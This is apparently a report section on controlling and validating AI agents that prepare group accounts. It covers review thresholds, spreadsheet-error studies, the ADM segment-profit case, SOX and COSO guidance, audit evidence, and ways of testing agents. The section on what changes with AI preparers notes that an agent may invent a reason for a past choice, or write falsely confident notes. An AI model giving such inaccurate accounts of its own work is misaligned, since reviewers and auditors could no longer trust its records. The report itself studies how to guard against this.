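Of the remedies, training has the least evidence so far. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on this idea. An equivalent exercise for accountants would show each reviewer which of the group's past errors they had approved.

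## Which errors in group accounts does human review catch or miss?

Reviewers of group accounts usually work from summaries, so they check far fewer figures against their sources than the participants in the emissions experiment did. A reviewer typically starts by comparing each line of the group accounts with last year's figure and the budget, and asks for an explanation wherever the difference exceeds a threshold. The reviewer then reads the list of eliminations and other group-level adjustments, looking for new or unusually large entries. Finally, finance staff at the subsidiaries answer questions, and the reviewer decides whether the answers are good enough.

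Human review can miss errors at every step. The list of adjustments contains only entries that somebody made, so a missing entry for unrealised profit is easy to overlook unless the reviewer has last year's list or knows that B still holds some of A's goods. If the reviewer asks why B's stock rose, B's staff may correctly answer that a large delivery came from A, but they don't know what the goods cost A. Reviewers don't ask local staff about differences below the threshold.

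### What a threshold hides

Suppose the agent does not eliminate the unrealised profit, so it reports a group profit of 16.0 instead of 15.0. The reviewer asks only about figures that differ from budget by more than 2.0.

| Budgeted profit | Real difference (profit of 15.0) | Difference the reviewer sees (16.0) | Does the reviewer ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 | Yes |
| 14.6 | +0.4 | +1.4 | No |
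| 16.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | No |
| 17.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | No |

The missing 1.0 is above the group's materiality threshold of 0.75, but it leads to a question only if profit was already more than 1.0 above budget. In the last row, the error hides a real shortfall of 2.5 that the reviewer would otherwise have asked about.

The next table shows how the threshold affects the number of needless questions and the chance of asking about a line that is 1.0 too high. It assumes that the real differences from budget follow a bell curve around zero. Their standard deviation measures their typical size.

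| Threshold | Standard deviation of real differences | Questions per 100 correct lines | Chance of a question about the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 5 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 32 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 62 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 | 50% |

The last row shows what happens if the controller updates the budget for known changes, such as the purchase of C, and this halves the typical difference. The reviewer can then halve the threshold too without asking more needless questions, which raises the chance of asking about the error from 16% to 50%. Asking still reveals the error only if somebody recognises that the usual explanation is wrong.

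Many companies' review thresholds combine an amount with a percentage, and whether the rule says "or" or "and" can determine whether a reviewer catches an error. If the agent leaves A's sale to B in the accounts, group revenue is 155 instead of 145. Against a budget of 145, the difference is 10, or 6.9%. A reviewer who asks about differences above 2.0 *or* 10% will ask about it, but one who asks only about differences above both 2.0 *and* 10% will not.

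Surprisingly little research supports looking over figures to see whether they are reasonable. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) found no evidence that this kind of check substantially reduces errors, or even that it catches the most serious ones. The paper was about informal checks of spreadsheets. Comparing figures with a good budget is more systematic and may well work better, but a controller shouldn't assume that a large error will stand out.

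### People looking for errors in spreadsheets

The best controlled evidence on detailed review comes from experiments with spreadsheets. These predate AI preparers, so the errors were either people's own mistakes or planted by researchers, but the task is close to what group accountants do. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) cites surveys which found that at least 80% of companies used spreadsheets in financial reporting. Even companies with dedicated software often used them for end-of-period adjustments.

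| Who looked for errors | Share found |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 people in nine experiments, on average | 60% |
| 60 students, working alone | 63% |
| The same students in groups of three | 83% |
| Students checking other students' real mistakes | 56% |
| 65 people with almost seven years' spreadsheet experience on average | 37% |

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives the average for the nine experiments. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) compares individuals with groups, using students who looked for eight planted errors and had to take their time.

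Working in groups helped most with the errors that were hardest for individuals to detect. However, the groups only pooled the errors their members had already found, and one group dropped an error that a member had spotted. Reviewers could therefore probably work separately and combine their lists without a meeting.

Groups of three students found 83% of the errors. They would have found 95% (1 − 0.37³) if each student had a 63% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others. The groups probably fell short because some errors were hard for everybody.

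Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, used spreadsheets containing 97 mistakes that students had actually made. Other students found 69% of execution errors, where the idea is right but is entered wrongly, and 48% of planning errors, where the idea itself is wrong. Typing A's 40% margin as 4% would be an execution error, while treating the 40% as a markup on cost would be a planning error. More than four fifths of the mistakes in the experiment were planning errors. Participants in the emissions experiment similarly caught far more wrong digits than breaches of the definitions.

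Two general-purpose checking tools did much worse than the students, usefully flagging only about one in 200 errors. Such tools look for formulas that seem odd, but a formula can look normal even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. The fixed checks on a consolidation avoid this problem because they calculate the right answer independently.

The evidence on omissions is mixed. Panko reports that people tend to find very few of them, and *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) adds that the students in the 1999 experiment found them much less often than other errors. But when Warren Anderson tested 65 experienced users in 2004, 58% noticed that a formula left out a variable, the highest rate for any of the 15 errors in the results that Aurigemma and Panko reproduce. This may be because a reviewer can still see an incomplete formula, whereas a cost that nobody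 entered leaves nothing to look at. A missing elimination is more like the missing cost.

Experience made little difference to how many errors people found. In one experiment that Panko describes, certified accountants found only slightly more errors than other participants. Experienced spreadsheet developers worked faster than beginners but found almost the same share of errors. This is a reason to doubt that a senior reviewer can make up for a missing check, although knowledge of the particular group may matter more than general experience.

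These studies also show that a controller who compares an AI agent with a perfect human preparer will judge it too harshly, though the agent's errors may be larger or harder to find. Panko reports that people working alone made errors in 3.9% of spreadsheet cells across 14 laboratory studies. If a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, about 1.6 per 100 cells remain. Intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of them.

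### Archer-Daniels-Midland

Errors can also survive when many people know about them. Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), an American agricultural company, reports a profit for each of its three business segments. The segments sell to one another, and ADM told investors that it recorded these sales at approximately market prices. It also repeatedly told them that profit at Nutrition, its smallest segment, would grow by 15 to 20% a year.

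According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), executives changed the terms of internal sales when Nutrition was at risk of missing its targets. These changes moved $4.7 million of profit to Nutrition in 2019, $20.7 million in 2021 and $9.1 million in 2022. Without the 2021 changes, Nutrition's profit would have grown by 17% instead of the reported 20%.

ADM and two former executives settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and ADM agreed to pay a $40 million penalty. GRC Report's *SEC Targets ADM & Former Executives Over Profit Adjustments* notes that the SEC is suing another former executive, so the SEC's claims about him are allegations.

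ADM's own corrections were larger than the adjustments in the order. The table shows the operating profits, in millions of dollars, from ADM's amended annual report for 2023 (*Form 10-K/A*).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition, as first reported | 691 | 736 | 458 |
| Nutrition, corrected | 632 | 668 | 427 |
| Change in Nutrition | −59 | −68 | −31 |
| Change in Ag Services and Oilseeds | +24 | +15 | +1 |
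| Change in Carbohydrate Solutions | +35 | +53 | +30 |
| **Change in the three together** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

ADM's corrections didn't change the group's income statement, balance sheet, cash flows or equity, because consolidation removes internal sales. Rerunning the consolidation would not have revealed any error in the totals.

An ordinary materiality threshold wouldn't have helped either. The largest correction, $68 million in 2022, was 1.3% of the group's pre-tax earnings of $5.2 billion but 10% of Nutrition's corrected profit. Investors cared about Nutrition, and ADM's share price fell 24% on the first trading day after the company announced an investigation into the segment's accounting. For the example group, this is a reason to set separate thresholds for each company, especially for B, where internal prices also affect how much profit belongs to the outside owners.

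Neither document directly explains why reviewers didn't stop the adjustments, but both suggest reasons. ADM reported a material weakness in its controls over how it measured and reported sales between segments, meaning a gap that could let a material error through. The adjustments also had paperwork and senior approval, so a reviewer who checked only for a document and a signature would have found both. In 2019 the finance chief told an employee to document the transaction carefully, and in 2021 two executives preferred to call a rebate "risk sharing" because "rebate" made it sound like a gift.

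Comparing Nutrition's results with its targets could even have misled a reviewer. An adjustment designed to meet a target brings the result closer to that target, so the reviewer has less reason to question it.

In this case, noticing the problem wasn't enough to get it corrected. Executives questioned the support for one version of the 2021 adjustment, and another executive rejected a retroactive rebate in 2022 before approving it. The SEC also notes that some bonus plans for eligible employees, including the three executives it accused, depended partly on Nutrition's profit.

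ADM identified the weakness during an investigation by outside lawyers, after learning of possible misconduct. It had also reported many sales within a segment as sales between segments, and the investigation didn't lead to a complete correction at first. In March 2024, ADM corrected its 2022 figure for sales between segments from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion. Later that year, while testing its new controls, it found further errors and reduced the figure to $3.1 billion. A rule comparing the seller's segment with the buyer's would probably have caught many of these mistakes.

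ADM is only one company, and the adjustments in the SEC's order were deliberate, so the case is weak evidence of how often reviewers miss honest mistakes. But it shows that group totals can be right while figures that matter to investors are wrong.

### Which check finds which error?

The table compares three ways of finding ten errors from the example group. "Comparison" means comparing the figures with last year and the budget, and "detailed review" means that a person reads the entries and supporting documents. The letters show the basis for each judgement:

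- **M:** an experiment measured how well people or software found a similar error.
- **C:** a real case supports the judgement.
- **R:** the judgement rests only on reasoning from the example.

| Error | Fixed check | Comparison | Detailed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group profit copied wrongly into the cash flow statement | Likely (M) | Only if large (R) | Likely (M) |
| C's submission missing | Likely (C) | Only if the budget includes C (R) | Unlikely (R) |
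| C's freight in the wrong cost line | Unlikely (R) | Likely in C's figures, unlikely in the group's (R) | Unlikely (M) |
| Two invoices wrongly paired | Likely if both have numbers (R) | Unlikely (R) | Only if in the sample (R) |
| Goods in transit booked as an exchange loss | Likely (R) | Unlikely (R) | Likely if the reviewer opens the delivery records (R) |
| Unrealised profit not eliminated | Likely if stock records are right (R) | Unlikely with a threshold of 2.0 (R) | Uncertain (M) |
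| A's sale to B left in revenue | Likely if coded to B (R) | Likely (R) | Possible (R) |
| B's profit translated at the closing rate | Likely (R) | Unlikely (R) | About even (M) |
| Internal price changed to move profit | Unlikely (C) | Unlikely (C) | Only with the contract and market prices (C) |
| P has lost control of C | Unlikely (R) | Unlikely (R) | Only if somebody knows what happened (R) |

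Of the table's 30 entries, 21 rest on reasoning alone, and the other nine rest on measurements from related tasks, not consolidations. For example, the "about even" rating for a wrong exchange rate is based on students finding 48% of planning errors in spreadsheets, and the "likely" rating for the fixed check on copied figures is based on the earlier test on the accounts of 43 companies. A controller should therefore treat the table as a starting point for tests on the group's own data.

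Comparison is the weakest method for most of these errors, though reviews often start with it. It works well for A's sale to B because the error is large and affects a line that people watch. Fixed checks are much better when the right answer follows from data the group already has. They are weak for C's freight, the changed internal price and the loss of control, because somebody has to know a policy, a motive or an event. Reviewers can help most with these three, but the low detection rate for policy breaches suggests they need the policy in front of them and enough time to apply it.

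### What changes when an AI prepares the accounts

An agent may make the same error in every company's accounts. Suppose staff at companies A and B correctly include freight in cost of sales, but staff at C put it in distribution costs. C's gross margin then looks high next to the other two. If one agent makes this mistake for all three companies, no margin stands out. A comparison with the previous year would reveal the change in the first year, but after that both years' figures contain the mistake.

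An error repeated across companies gives reviewers several chances to notice it, but one reviewer who doesn't know the relevant policy will probably miss it every time. The group should therefore divide the companies among reviewers who know different parts of the business. When someone finds an error in one company, the group should immediately check all the others for it.

Explanations also become less useful for finding errors when an agent writes them. A bookkeeper's note such as "probably transit, will check" shows the reviewer where to look, but an agent may write equally confident notes about every difference. If the agent also drafts the subsidiary's answer to the reviewer's question, the answer may repeat a wrong assumption from the notes.

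A human preparer may also remember a doubt weeks later. Someone who estimated December's haulage costs may mention in January that the haulier had changed its prices. An agent may keep no record of having chosen between two possible figures, and may invent a reason for its choice if asked later. The software should therefore make the agent record its assumptions, rejected alternatives and unanswered questions while it works. The reviewer can then follow these up, though the record won't reveal doubts the agent never had.

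In an opinion piece for a magazine of the accounting body ACCA, Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at Ooredoo Qatar, argues that traditional reviews miss AI errors because companies designed them to catch human ones. One of his examples is a report by the accounting firm EY in Canada. It put the global market for loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30 to 50% of the points unused, but later put the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

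Ghani assumes that somebody reviewed the report, which seems likely, but he doesn't know how thoroughly. It was also a research report, not a set of accounts. AI may make reviewing harder, but reviewers in the spreadsheet experiments often missed human errors too, which suggests that much of the weakness in review existed before AI.

### What people add

People know things that aren't in the accounting system. The controller may have heard that P is negotiating to sell C, which could change how the group has to present C's figures. B's warehouse manager knows that a fire damaged some of A's goods on 30 December, even if the stock records still show them at full value. An agent could use this information if somebody wrote it down, but much of it comes up only in conversation. A short call to each subsidiary before the close may be more useful than another review of the totals. The controller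 can ask what changed this month, what went wrong, and which bills haven't arrived yet.

Knowing managers' incentives also helps a reviewer decide where to look. Suppose B's managers receive a bonus if B's profit reaches 5.0, and B reports exactly 5.0. The figure may be correct, but a late reduction in A's prices to B deserves more attention than the same change would in another company. ADM's adjustments fit this pattern, because executives started with the profit they needed, then asked employees to find adjustments that would produce it.

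A reviewer who shares in the bonus may have a reason not to question internal price changes, so someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result, such as an internal auditor, should review them. Fixed code can list every price change made after the original sale and its effect on each company's profit. The reviewer can then read the sales contract and consider whether the selling company would have given an outside customer the same discount.

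## What do control frameworks and auditors require before the output is relied on?

An internal auditor who questions a late change in A's prices needs to know who proposed it, who approved it and on what evidence. The group's outside auditors need the same information about every important consolidation entry. If P is listed in the United States or the United Kingdom, its leaders may also have to state publicly whether the group's controls work.

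### Who answers for the accounts?

Under Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's principal executive and financial officers must certify its reports. Management must also assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, which covers the procedures that prevent or find material errors in the accounts. Larger companies also need their auditor's opinion on these controls under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*.

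A single material weakness makes the controls ineffective, even if no error has occurred. Suppose P's agent can post eliminations without anyone's approval. Even if every elimination this year is right, P could still have a material weakness, because there may be a reasonable possibility that a material error would not be prevented or caught.

A company that buys the agent from a vendor is still responsible for internal control over its work, because under AS 2201 a vendor's service that forms part of a company's information system is also part of that company's internal control. The standard excludes audit procedures from a company's internal control, so the controller can't count on the auditors to catch what the group's own checks miss.

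The UK rules are newer and more flexible. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) covers commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds in the relevant listing categories, wherever they are incorporated. A company can depart from a provision if it explains why. Under Provision 29, the board should now declare whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance-sheet date. This provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, and reporting starts in 2027, according to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* (2026).

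The table compares the two systems, drawing partly on the FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024*.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Management, including the officers who certify | The board as a whole |
| Which controls | Those over financial reporting | All material controls, including non-financial ones |
| Who judges the report | The SEC enforces the rules | Shareholders consider the content |
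| Auditor's role | Gives an opinion on the controls of larger companies | Reads the declaration but need not test the controls |

According to the FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026), auditors consider whether the declaration conflicts with the accounts or with what they learned during the audit, but their opinion on the accounts doesn't cover the declaration.

Each UK board decides which controls are material. The FRC believes that most companies have identified 30 to 50, so P's board would probably include only a few from the consolidation, such as the approval of group-level entries. The board generally doesn't have to report a failure the company fixed before the balance-sheet date, unless it had become public. But if a vendor replaces the agent's model on 20 December, P has very little time to find out whether its controls still work on 31 December, its balance-sheet date.

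Fewer US companies may need an auditor's opinion on their controls. Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) explains that an SEC proposal issued in May 2026 would generally limit the requirement to companies that have reported for at least five years and whose publicly held shares have been worth at least $2 billion for two years running. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* gives the SEC's estimate that about 81% of reporting companies would fall below this threshold, though they account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. The proposal isn't final, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) reports that final rules on some of the SEC's reforms are expected in early 2027. The exemption would not remove management's separate duty to assess the controls, and management's tests would matter more if no auditor repeated them.

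### COSO's guidance on generative AI

SEC rules require management to judge its controls against a recognised framework. A widely used one comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five accounting, finance and auditing bodies sponsor. It has five components and 17 principles. At COSO's request, Emett and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, applied the framework to generative AI. For the example group, the five components might mean:

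- **Control environment:** a named person owns the consolidation agent and has the authority to change it or switch it off.
- **Risk assessment:** the controller considers what could go wrong when P buys C or the vendor updates the model.
- **Control activities:** a person approves each elimination before fixed code posts it.
- **Information and communication:** staff can see which model and which source files produced an entry.
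- **Monitoring:** the controller tracks the agent's errors and repeats the tests.

COSO presents this guidance as general information, and it is not legally binding. A company could follow all of it and still have a material weakness, or could control its AI agents well by other means.

Emett and colleagues advise companies to treat the output of generative AI as a claim that needs evidence, and to ask whether they need generative AI at all, since fixed automation is sometimes more reliable. Fixed automation will usually be more reliable for calculating eliminations.

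Emett and colleagues define reliance more broadly than this report has so far for the example group. They count management as relying on AI whenever it uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a control works. A manager who approves a posting after looking only at the AI's match is therefore relying on the AI, even if nobody has tested it. In that case, they expect the company to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control.

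They class it as non-reliance when somebody repeats the matching for all items or a sample and documents the review, and the company may then need less evidence. This is generous when the sample is small, because if a reviewer repeats 10 of 1,000 matches, the other 990 still depend on the AI. A controller would do better to treat such a sample as a test of the agent and ask how much it shows about the remaining matches.

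### Reconciliations and agents

Emett and colleagues describe a reconciliation agent that posts a match only if its confidence score exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample of the new postings is then checked. The company also occasionally repeats some reconciliations by hand.

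In one of their examples, somebody had set a currency conversion wrongly for intercompany trade, so the software treated many matches as exceptions and the close took two days longer. The company then added an automatic exchange-rate check each morning and a dashboard for the controller. The error was fairly harmless because the exceptions made it visible. But if P's agent translated B's profit at the closing rate, the error would not appear on an exceptions list.

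The suggested measures have a similar weakness. They include the share of automatic postings within tolerance, the age of open exceptions, and how often staff reverse or override a posting. Suppose the agent posts 1,000 matches, 20 are wrong, and staff find and reverse five. The reversal rate is 0.5%, but the true error rate is 2%, because the reversal rate counts only the errors staff find. If staff stopped checking, it would fall to zero. The controller needs to compare the reversal rate with the error rate in a random sample.

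Emett and colleagues give an example of an agent that carries out several tasks in a row, much like P's consolidation. It collects trial balances, runs reconciliations, assigns questions to staff and compiles the answers for review. For such agents, they recommend naming a person responsible for the process, testing unusual cases, simulating any change in how the agent routes work, and showing users why it sent an item to a particular person. Possible measures include the number of overrides and the number of conflicts between duties that should be separate.

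A review can be worthless if it is routed to the wrong person. In another of their examples, an AI system sent the documents from an audit test to a junior employee because somebody had mislabelled the employee's expertise. If P's agent sent the split of B's profit to a reviewer who didn't know about B's preference shares, the record would still show a completed review.

A case called the vanishing accrual shows why a check outside the agent is valuable. A supplier switched from monthly to quarterly invoices, and the AI stopped recording the monthly cost because it had learned from past invoices. Staff noticed when they compared figures at month-end. The company then added an alert for changed invoice patterns, and the controller began reviewing the rules for automatic accruals at each close. The same error could easily occur with A's haulage costs.

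### What auditors look for

Auditors of US-listed companies must evaluate the period-end reporting process, including its inputs and outputs, the role of software, and the types of consolidating entries. When an AI agent does part of the work, they are likely to focus on four matters.

**Data.** Auditors need evidence that the information behind a control is accurate and complete. For electronic information from outside the company, the PCAOB now also requires them to understand where it came from and how the company handled it, and to test whether the company changed it or whether controls prevent such changes. The requirement covers audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. In July 2025, the US audit profession's Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025) reported that some firms were worried about whether they could comply.

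The PCAOB (2025) won't object if the auditor skips separate tests of information, provided the auditor concludes there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has modified it in a way that makes it unreliable. That conclusion is easier to reach if fixed code downloads the central bank's exchange rates into a read-only file than if an agent reads them from a web page and types them into a table. The group can make any testing much easier by saving the original file.

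A review can compensate for a weakness elsewhere only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. If a manager of the example group asks only about differences above 2.0, the review is not precise enough, even if the manager documents it carefully.

**Auditors need evidence that the control works.** Under AS 2201, they can't conclude that a control is effective just because they found no errors in the accounts, so twelve correct closes aren't enough to show that the reviewer would catch a wrong elimination. Asking the reviewer isn't enough either. Auditors get progressively stronger evidence from watching the review, reading its documents and repeating it. For example, an auditor could repeat the review of unrealised profit by calculating the 1.0 from B's stock list and A's costs, then checking whether the reviewer's method gives the same figure.

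The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective even if it sometimes deviates from its design. Auditors must consider how each deviation affects the risk and the evidence they need. For example, one late approval of a small match is much less serious than an elimination posted without any approval.

Auditors can leave out subsidiaries that, even together, present no reasonable possibility of a material error. This is harder to justify when one agent prepares every company's figures, because it can repeat the same small error in all of them. C is normally within the scope of the audit because P bought it before the year end, though the SEC lets management exclude certain entities from its own assessment in some situations.

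Outside the United States, many auditors follow ISA 600 (Revised), the international standard for group audits. It requires the group's auditor to evaluate whether the accounts include every company they should, and whether the consolidation adjustments are appropriate, complete and accurate. The dated list of companies and the proofs of equity are useful evidence for both.

### Why one test can be enough for fixed code

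Under AS 2201, auditors who have tested an entirely automated control can conclude in later years that it still works without repeating the test, a method called benchmarking. They must first verify that the control hasn't changed and that the controls over program changes, access and computer operations remain effective.

Benchmarking suits the fixed code that calculates the unrealised profit, but the result also depends on tables and other data, so somebody must check at each close that A's costs are right. The PCAOB also gives the example of a control built for files that contain only positive amounts, which stops working when negative amounts appear. P's code could fail this way the first time A sends B a credit note. Auditors therefore have to repeat the original test after a while.

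One correct answer is much weaker evidence of reliability when an agent's answers can vary. Suppose the agent chooses the right ownership percentage for B 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will probably pass a single test, but its chance of being right in all twelve monthly closes of a year is only 0.95^12, or about 54%. The controller needs to test the agent on a sample of cases, often with several attempts at each.

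Model updates are another obstacle. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when changes to the program are unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code. Customers can't alter a language model that runs on a vendor's servers either, but the vendor can, perhaps without much notice. A test done in March may therefore not apply to the model P uses in December.

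Emett and colleagues would put prompts, thresholds and the collections of documents an agent searches under the same change controls as other important settings. For P, this could work as follows:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New closing rate for B | The rate, against an approved source |
| New formula for unrealised profit | All test cases for the fixed code |
| New wording in the agent's prompt | The agent's test cases, with repeated attempts |
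| New model from the vendor | The same cases, plus the checks on the agent's work that use AI |
| New version of the group's accounting policy | Cases whose right answer depends on the policy |

Staff should test any change to the agent before it is used in a live close. In one of Emett and colleagues' examples, a legal team found that a vendor's update had made its software worse at reading scanned documents, and went back to the previous version within 24 hours. A finance team could do the same only if the vendor kept the old model available. Otherwise, staff need to be able to finish the close without the agent.

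### Keeping duties and access separate

Companies usually don't let one person create, approve and post the same entry. KPMG warns that a chain of agents can combine these roles in one process, particularly if the agents share a model. Giving the agents different names and user accounts isn't enough, because an administrator who can edit the prompts of both the agent that proposes an entry and the one that approves it controls both steps.

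A simple division of rights for the example group would be:

| | Propose an entry | Approve it | Post it | Change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation agent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Group accountant | Yes | Only others' entries | No | No |
| Fixed code | No | No | Only approved entries | No |
| Administrator | No | No | No | Only with a second person's approval |

The "rules" here include prompts and tolerances as well as program code. KPMG recommends reviewing an agent's special access rights periodically and making sure people can intervene or shut it down. Both are more important in a small finance team, where the administrator may also be the accountant who approves entries. If the group can't separate those jobs, someone outside the team should review the log of rule changes.

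A vendor's assurance report can provide some of the evidence, depending on the period and controls it covers. Under AS 2201, a report that describes controls without testing them is not evidence that they work in practice. If the report covers January to September and the vendor changes its model in November, the report gives no direct evidence about the model used at the year end, and auditors would need to consider the change. The controller should also find out whether the vendor gets its model from another company and, if so, whether the report covers that company's controls.

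The conclusions in some vendors' reports depend on customers carrying out certain checks themselves. KPMG expects these checks to become more important as vendors add AI. If the vendor's report depends on customers reviewing every proposed elimination and P doesn't do this, P can't use the report's conclusions as they stand. AI certificates are even weaker evidence for this purpose because, according to KPMG, they generally don't directly address the risks in a company's own financial reporting process.

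### The choice of validation methods

KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025) lists five ways to control AI, which it attributes to Amie Thuener, the controller of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The first is review by a human expert. The other four would each tell P's controller something different:

- **Performance testing** uses cases with known answers, such as the example group with C's submission missing. It measures errors of the kinds in the test data and says little about other kinds.
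- **A second AI model** can check the first, although both may make the same mistake.
- **Data analytics** looks for unusual patterns in the agent's output. If the agent explained 10% of differences as goods in transit last year and 60% this year, somebody should find out why. An error that the agent has made from the start may not look unusual.
- **Third-party assessment** brings in someone who doesn't depend on the agent's success. The assessor needs P's own data, because a product that works well for other groups may still misread B's shareholder agreement.

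Emett and colleagues list the same five methods, but they would also allow a comparison with a fixed algorithm instead of a second model. Recalculating the unrealised profit from stock records is one example.

KPMG expects companies to move gradually from heavy human review to more automated and AI-based controls as confidence in the models grows. KPMG sells audits and advice on AI, so it has a commercial interest in this change. The forecast is plausible for recalculation and simple matching, where people are slow and miss many errors. It is much less convincing for deciding whether one company controls another or whether a price change has a proper business reason. Confidence in a model is also a poor reason to remove reviewers if nobody was checking for errors while that confidence grew.

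SEC staff were more cautious at the same conference, according to KPMG's summary. Anita Doutt stressed audit trails, explainable results and continuous monitoring, and she still considered human judgement essential. Nigel James wanted boards and committees to have the expertise to assess AI risks. These remarks suggest what a company should be ready to explain if the SEC asks about its accounts, though they aren't rules.

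### A record for one elimination

The controller needs a record that lets someone else check an entry without asking the agent what it meant. For the unrealised profit, it could look like this:

| Item | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Inputs | B's approved stock list (2.3 from A), the transit adjustment (0.2) and A's cost records (1.5), with a hash of each file |
| Model | Provider, model version, prompt version, settings and tools used |
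| Proposed entry | Debit cost of sales 1.0, credit stock 1.0, with the agent's original output |
| Assumptions | Goods in transit belong to B, and none of the goods has lost value |
| Rejected alternative | 0.92, which leaves out the goods in transit |
| Support | Stock list, cost records, dispatch note and January receipt |
| Checks run | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, no difference from the proposal, with the time and code version |
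| Reviewer's action | Name, own estimate, documents opened, questions asked and answers received |
| Approval | Name, time and the number of the posted entry |

The log should keep the original output because running the same prompt again may produce a different entry or explanation. It should be stored where neither the agent nor its administrator can edit it. If the reviewer changes the proposed amount, the log should keep both figures and the reason for the change.

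Emett and colleagues want documentation to be in proportion to an item's importance, so small matches, such as those of 0.02, could share one record of the model, prompt and test results, with a line for each pair, rather than each having a full record. The log should also include rejected proposals. If the group keeps only the entries that people approved, the log will contain no errors by the agent, and the controller won't be able to estimate how often it makes them.

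## How much testing is enough to reduce the checking?

A controller can use a log that includes rejected proposals to see how often the agent was wrong, but only for closes in which people checked everything. Before reducing the checks, the controller needs to test the agent on cases with known answers.

No accounting standard explains how to validate an AI agent for consolidations, so the nearest guidance comes from auditing and banking. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* covers audit sampling. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises large banks to validate a model before its first use, compare its output with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. The banking guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, but a controller can still borrow its methods.

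### Past closes and parallel runs

The easiest test is to rerun past closes. The agent receives the submissions, rates and contracts as they stood at the time, and a program compares the agent's entries with those the group finally posted. If the files include the auditors' later corrections, the agent can copy them instead of working out the entries itself.

The posted entries may also be wrong. Suppose staff got 20 of 1,000 past entries wrong and the agent gets a different 20 wrong. The comparison shows 40 differences, which looks like a 4% error rate when the agent's true rate is 2%. If the agent learned from the old entries and repeats the staff's 20 mistakes, all 20 will be counted as correct. Someone therefore needs to check every difference against the source documents, preferably without knowing which entry is the agent's, and also check a random sample of the entries that agree.

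In a parallel run, the agent prepares the current close alongside the staff but posts nothing. Because the close is current, it has to deal with late files and new problems, and it can't have seen the answers. Staff should finish their own figures before they see the agent's. The agent should start each month from its own closing balances for the previous month, so that the test shows whether its errors build up, as errors did in AccountingBench.

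Parallel runs are slow and expensive. A year of double work produces only twelve results, including just one year end, and perhaps no acquisition.

### Seeded errors and repeated runs

Controllers can seed errors in a copy of real data to test the agent and the fixed checks as well as the reviewers, without waiting for a rare problem to occur. An error in the source data, such as an invoice entered twice, tests the whole process. An error placed in the agent's finished work tests only the checks and reviewers that come after it.

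In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing the detection results anonymously with the whole team and asking reviewers how confident they are before and after checking. Reviewers who are confident but often wrong are probably trusting the system too much.

People can only plant the kinds of error they think of, so someone who didn't design the checks should choose which errors to seed. The seeded errors must also stay in a copy of the accounts, because any left in the live accounts by mistake would make those accounts wrong.

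Repeating a run with identical inputs measures how much the agent's answers vary. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested AI agents that diagnose the causes of faults, giving each model three attempts at every case. The weaker model solved 32 to 36% of cases in only one or two of the three attempts, compared with 7 to 8% for the stronger model. With one method, the weaker model's overall score was 62%, 69% or 76% depending on the attempt, so a single attempt could have been misleading.

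Switching off a model's random choices may not make its output consistent. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial tasks, found that small models gave fully consistent output with randomness off, but a much larger one was consistent only 12.5% of the time.

Controllers should compare the entries from the repeated runs, not the explanations. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six older models repeat 19 office tasks ten times each. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time, even when the models had used the same tools in the same order. But where the order of tools was stable, 90% of attempts were correct, compared with 61% where it varied more. A change in the agent's usual steps is therefore a warning sign that is easy to check. Variation in the details passed to the tools didn't predict errors in those tasks, but it could in a consolidation, where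 one such detail is whether to use the closing or the average exchange rate.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that the answer is right. An agent could make the same mistake in ten runs out of ten, such as translating B's profit at the closing rate.

### Monitoring live use

Random sampling of the agent's work has to continue once the agent is in use, and later events provide another test. For example, if a December entry assumed that goods were in transit, the January warehouse receipt should confirm it.

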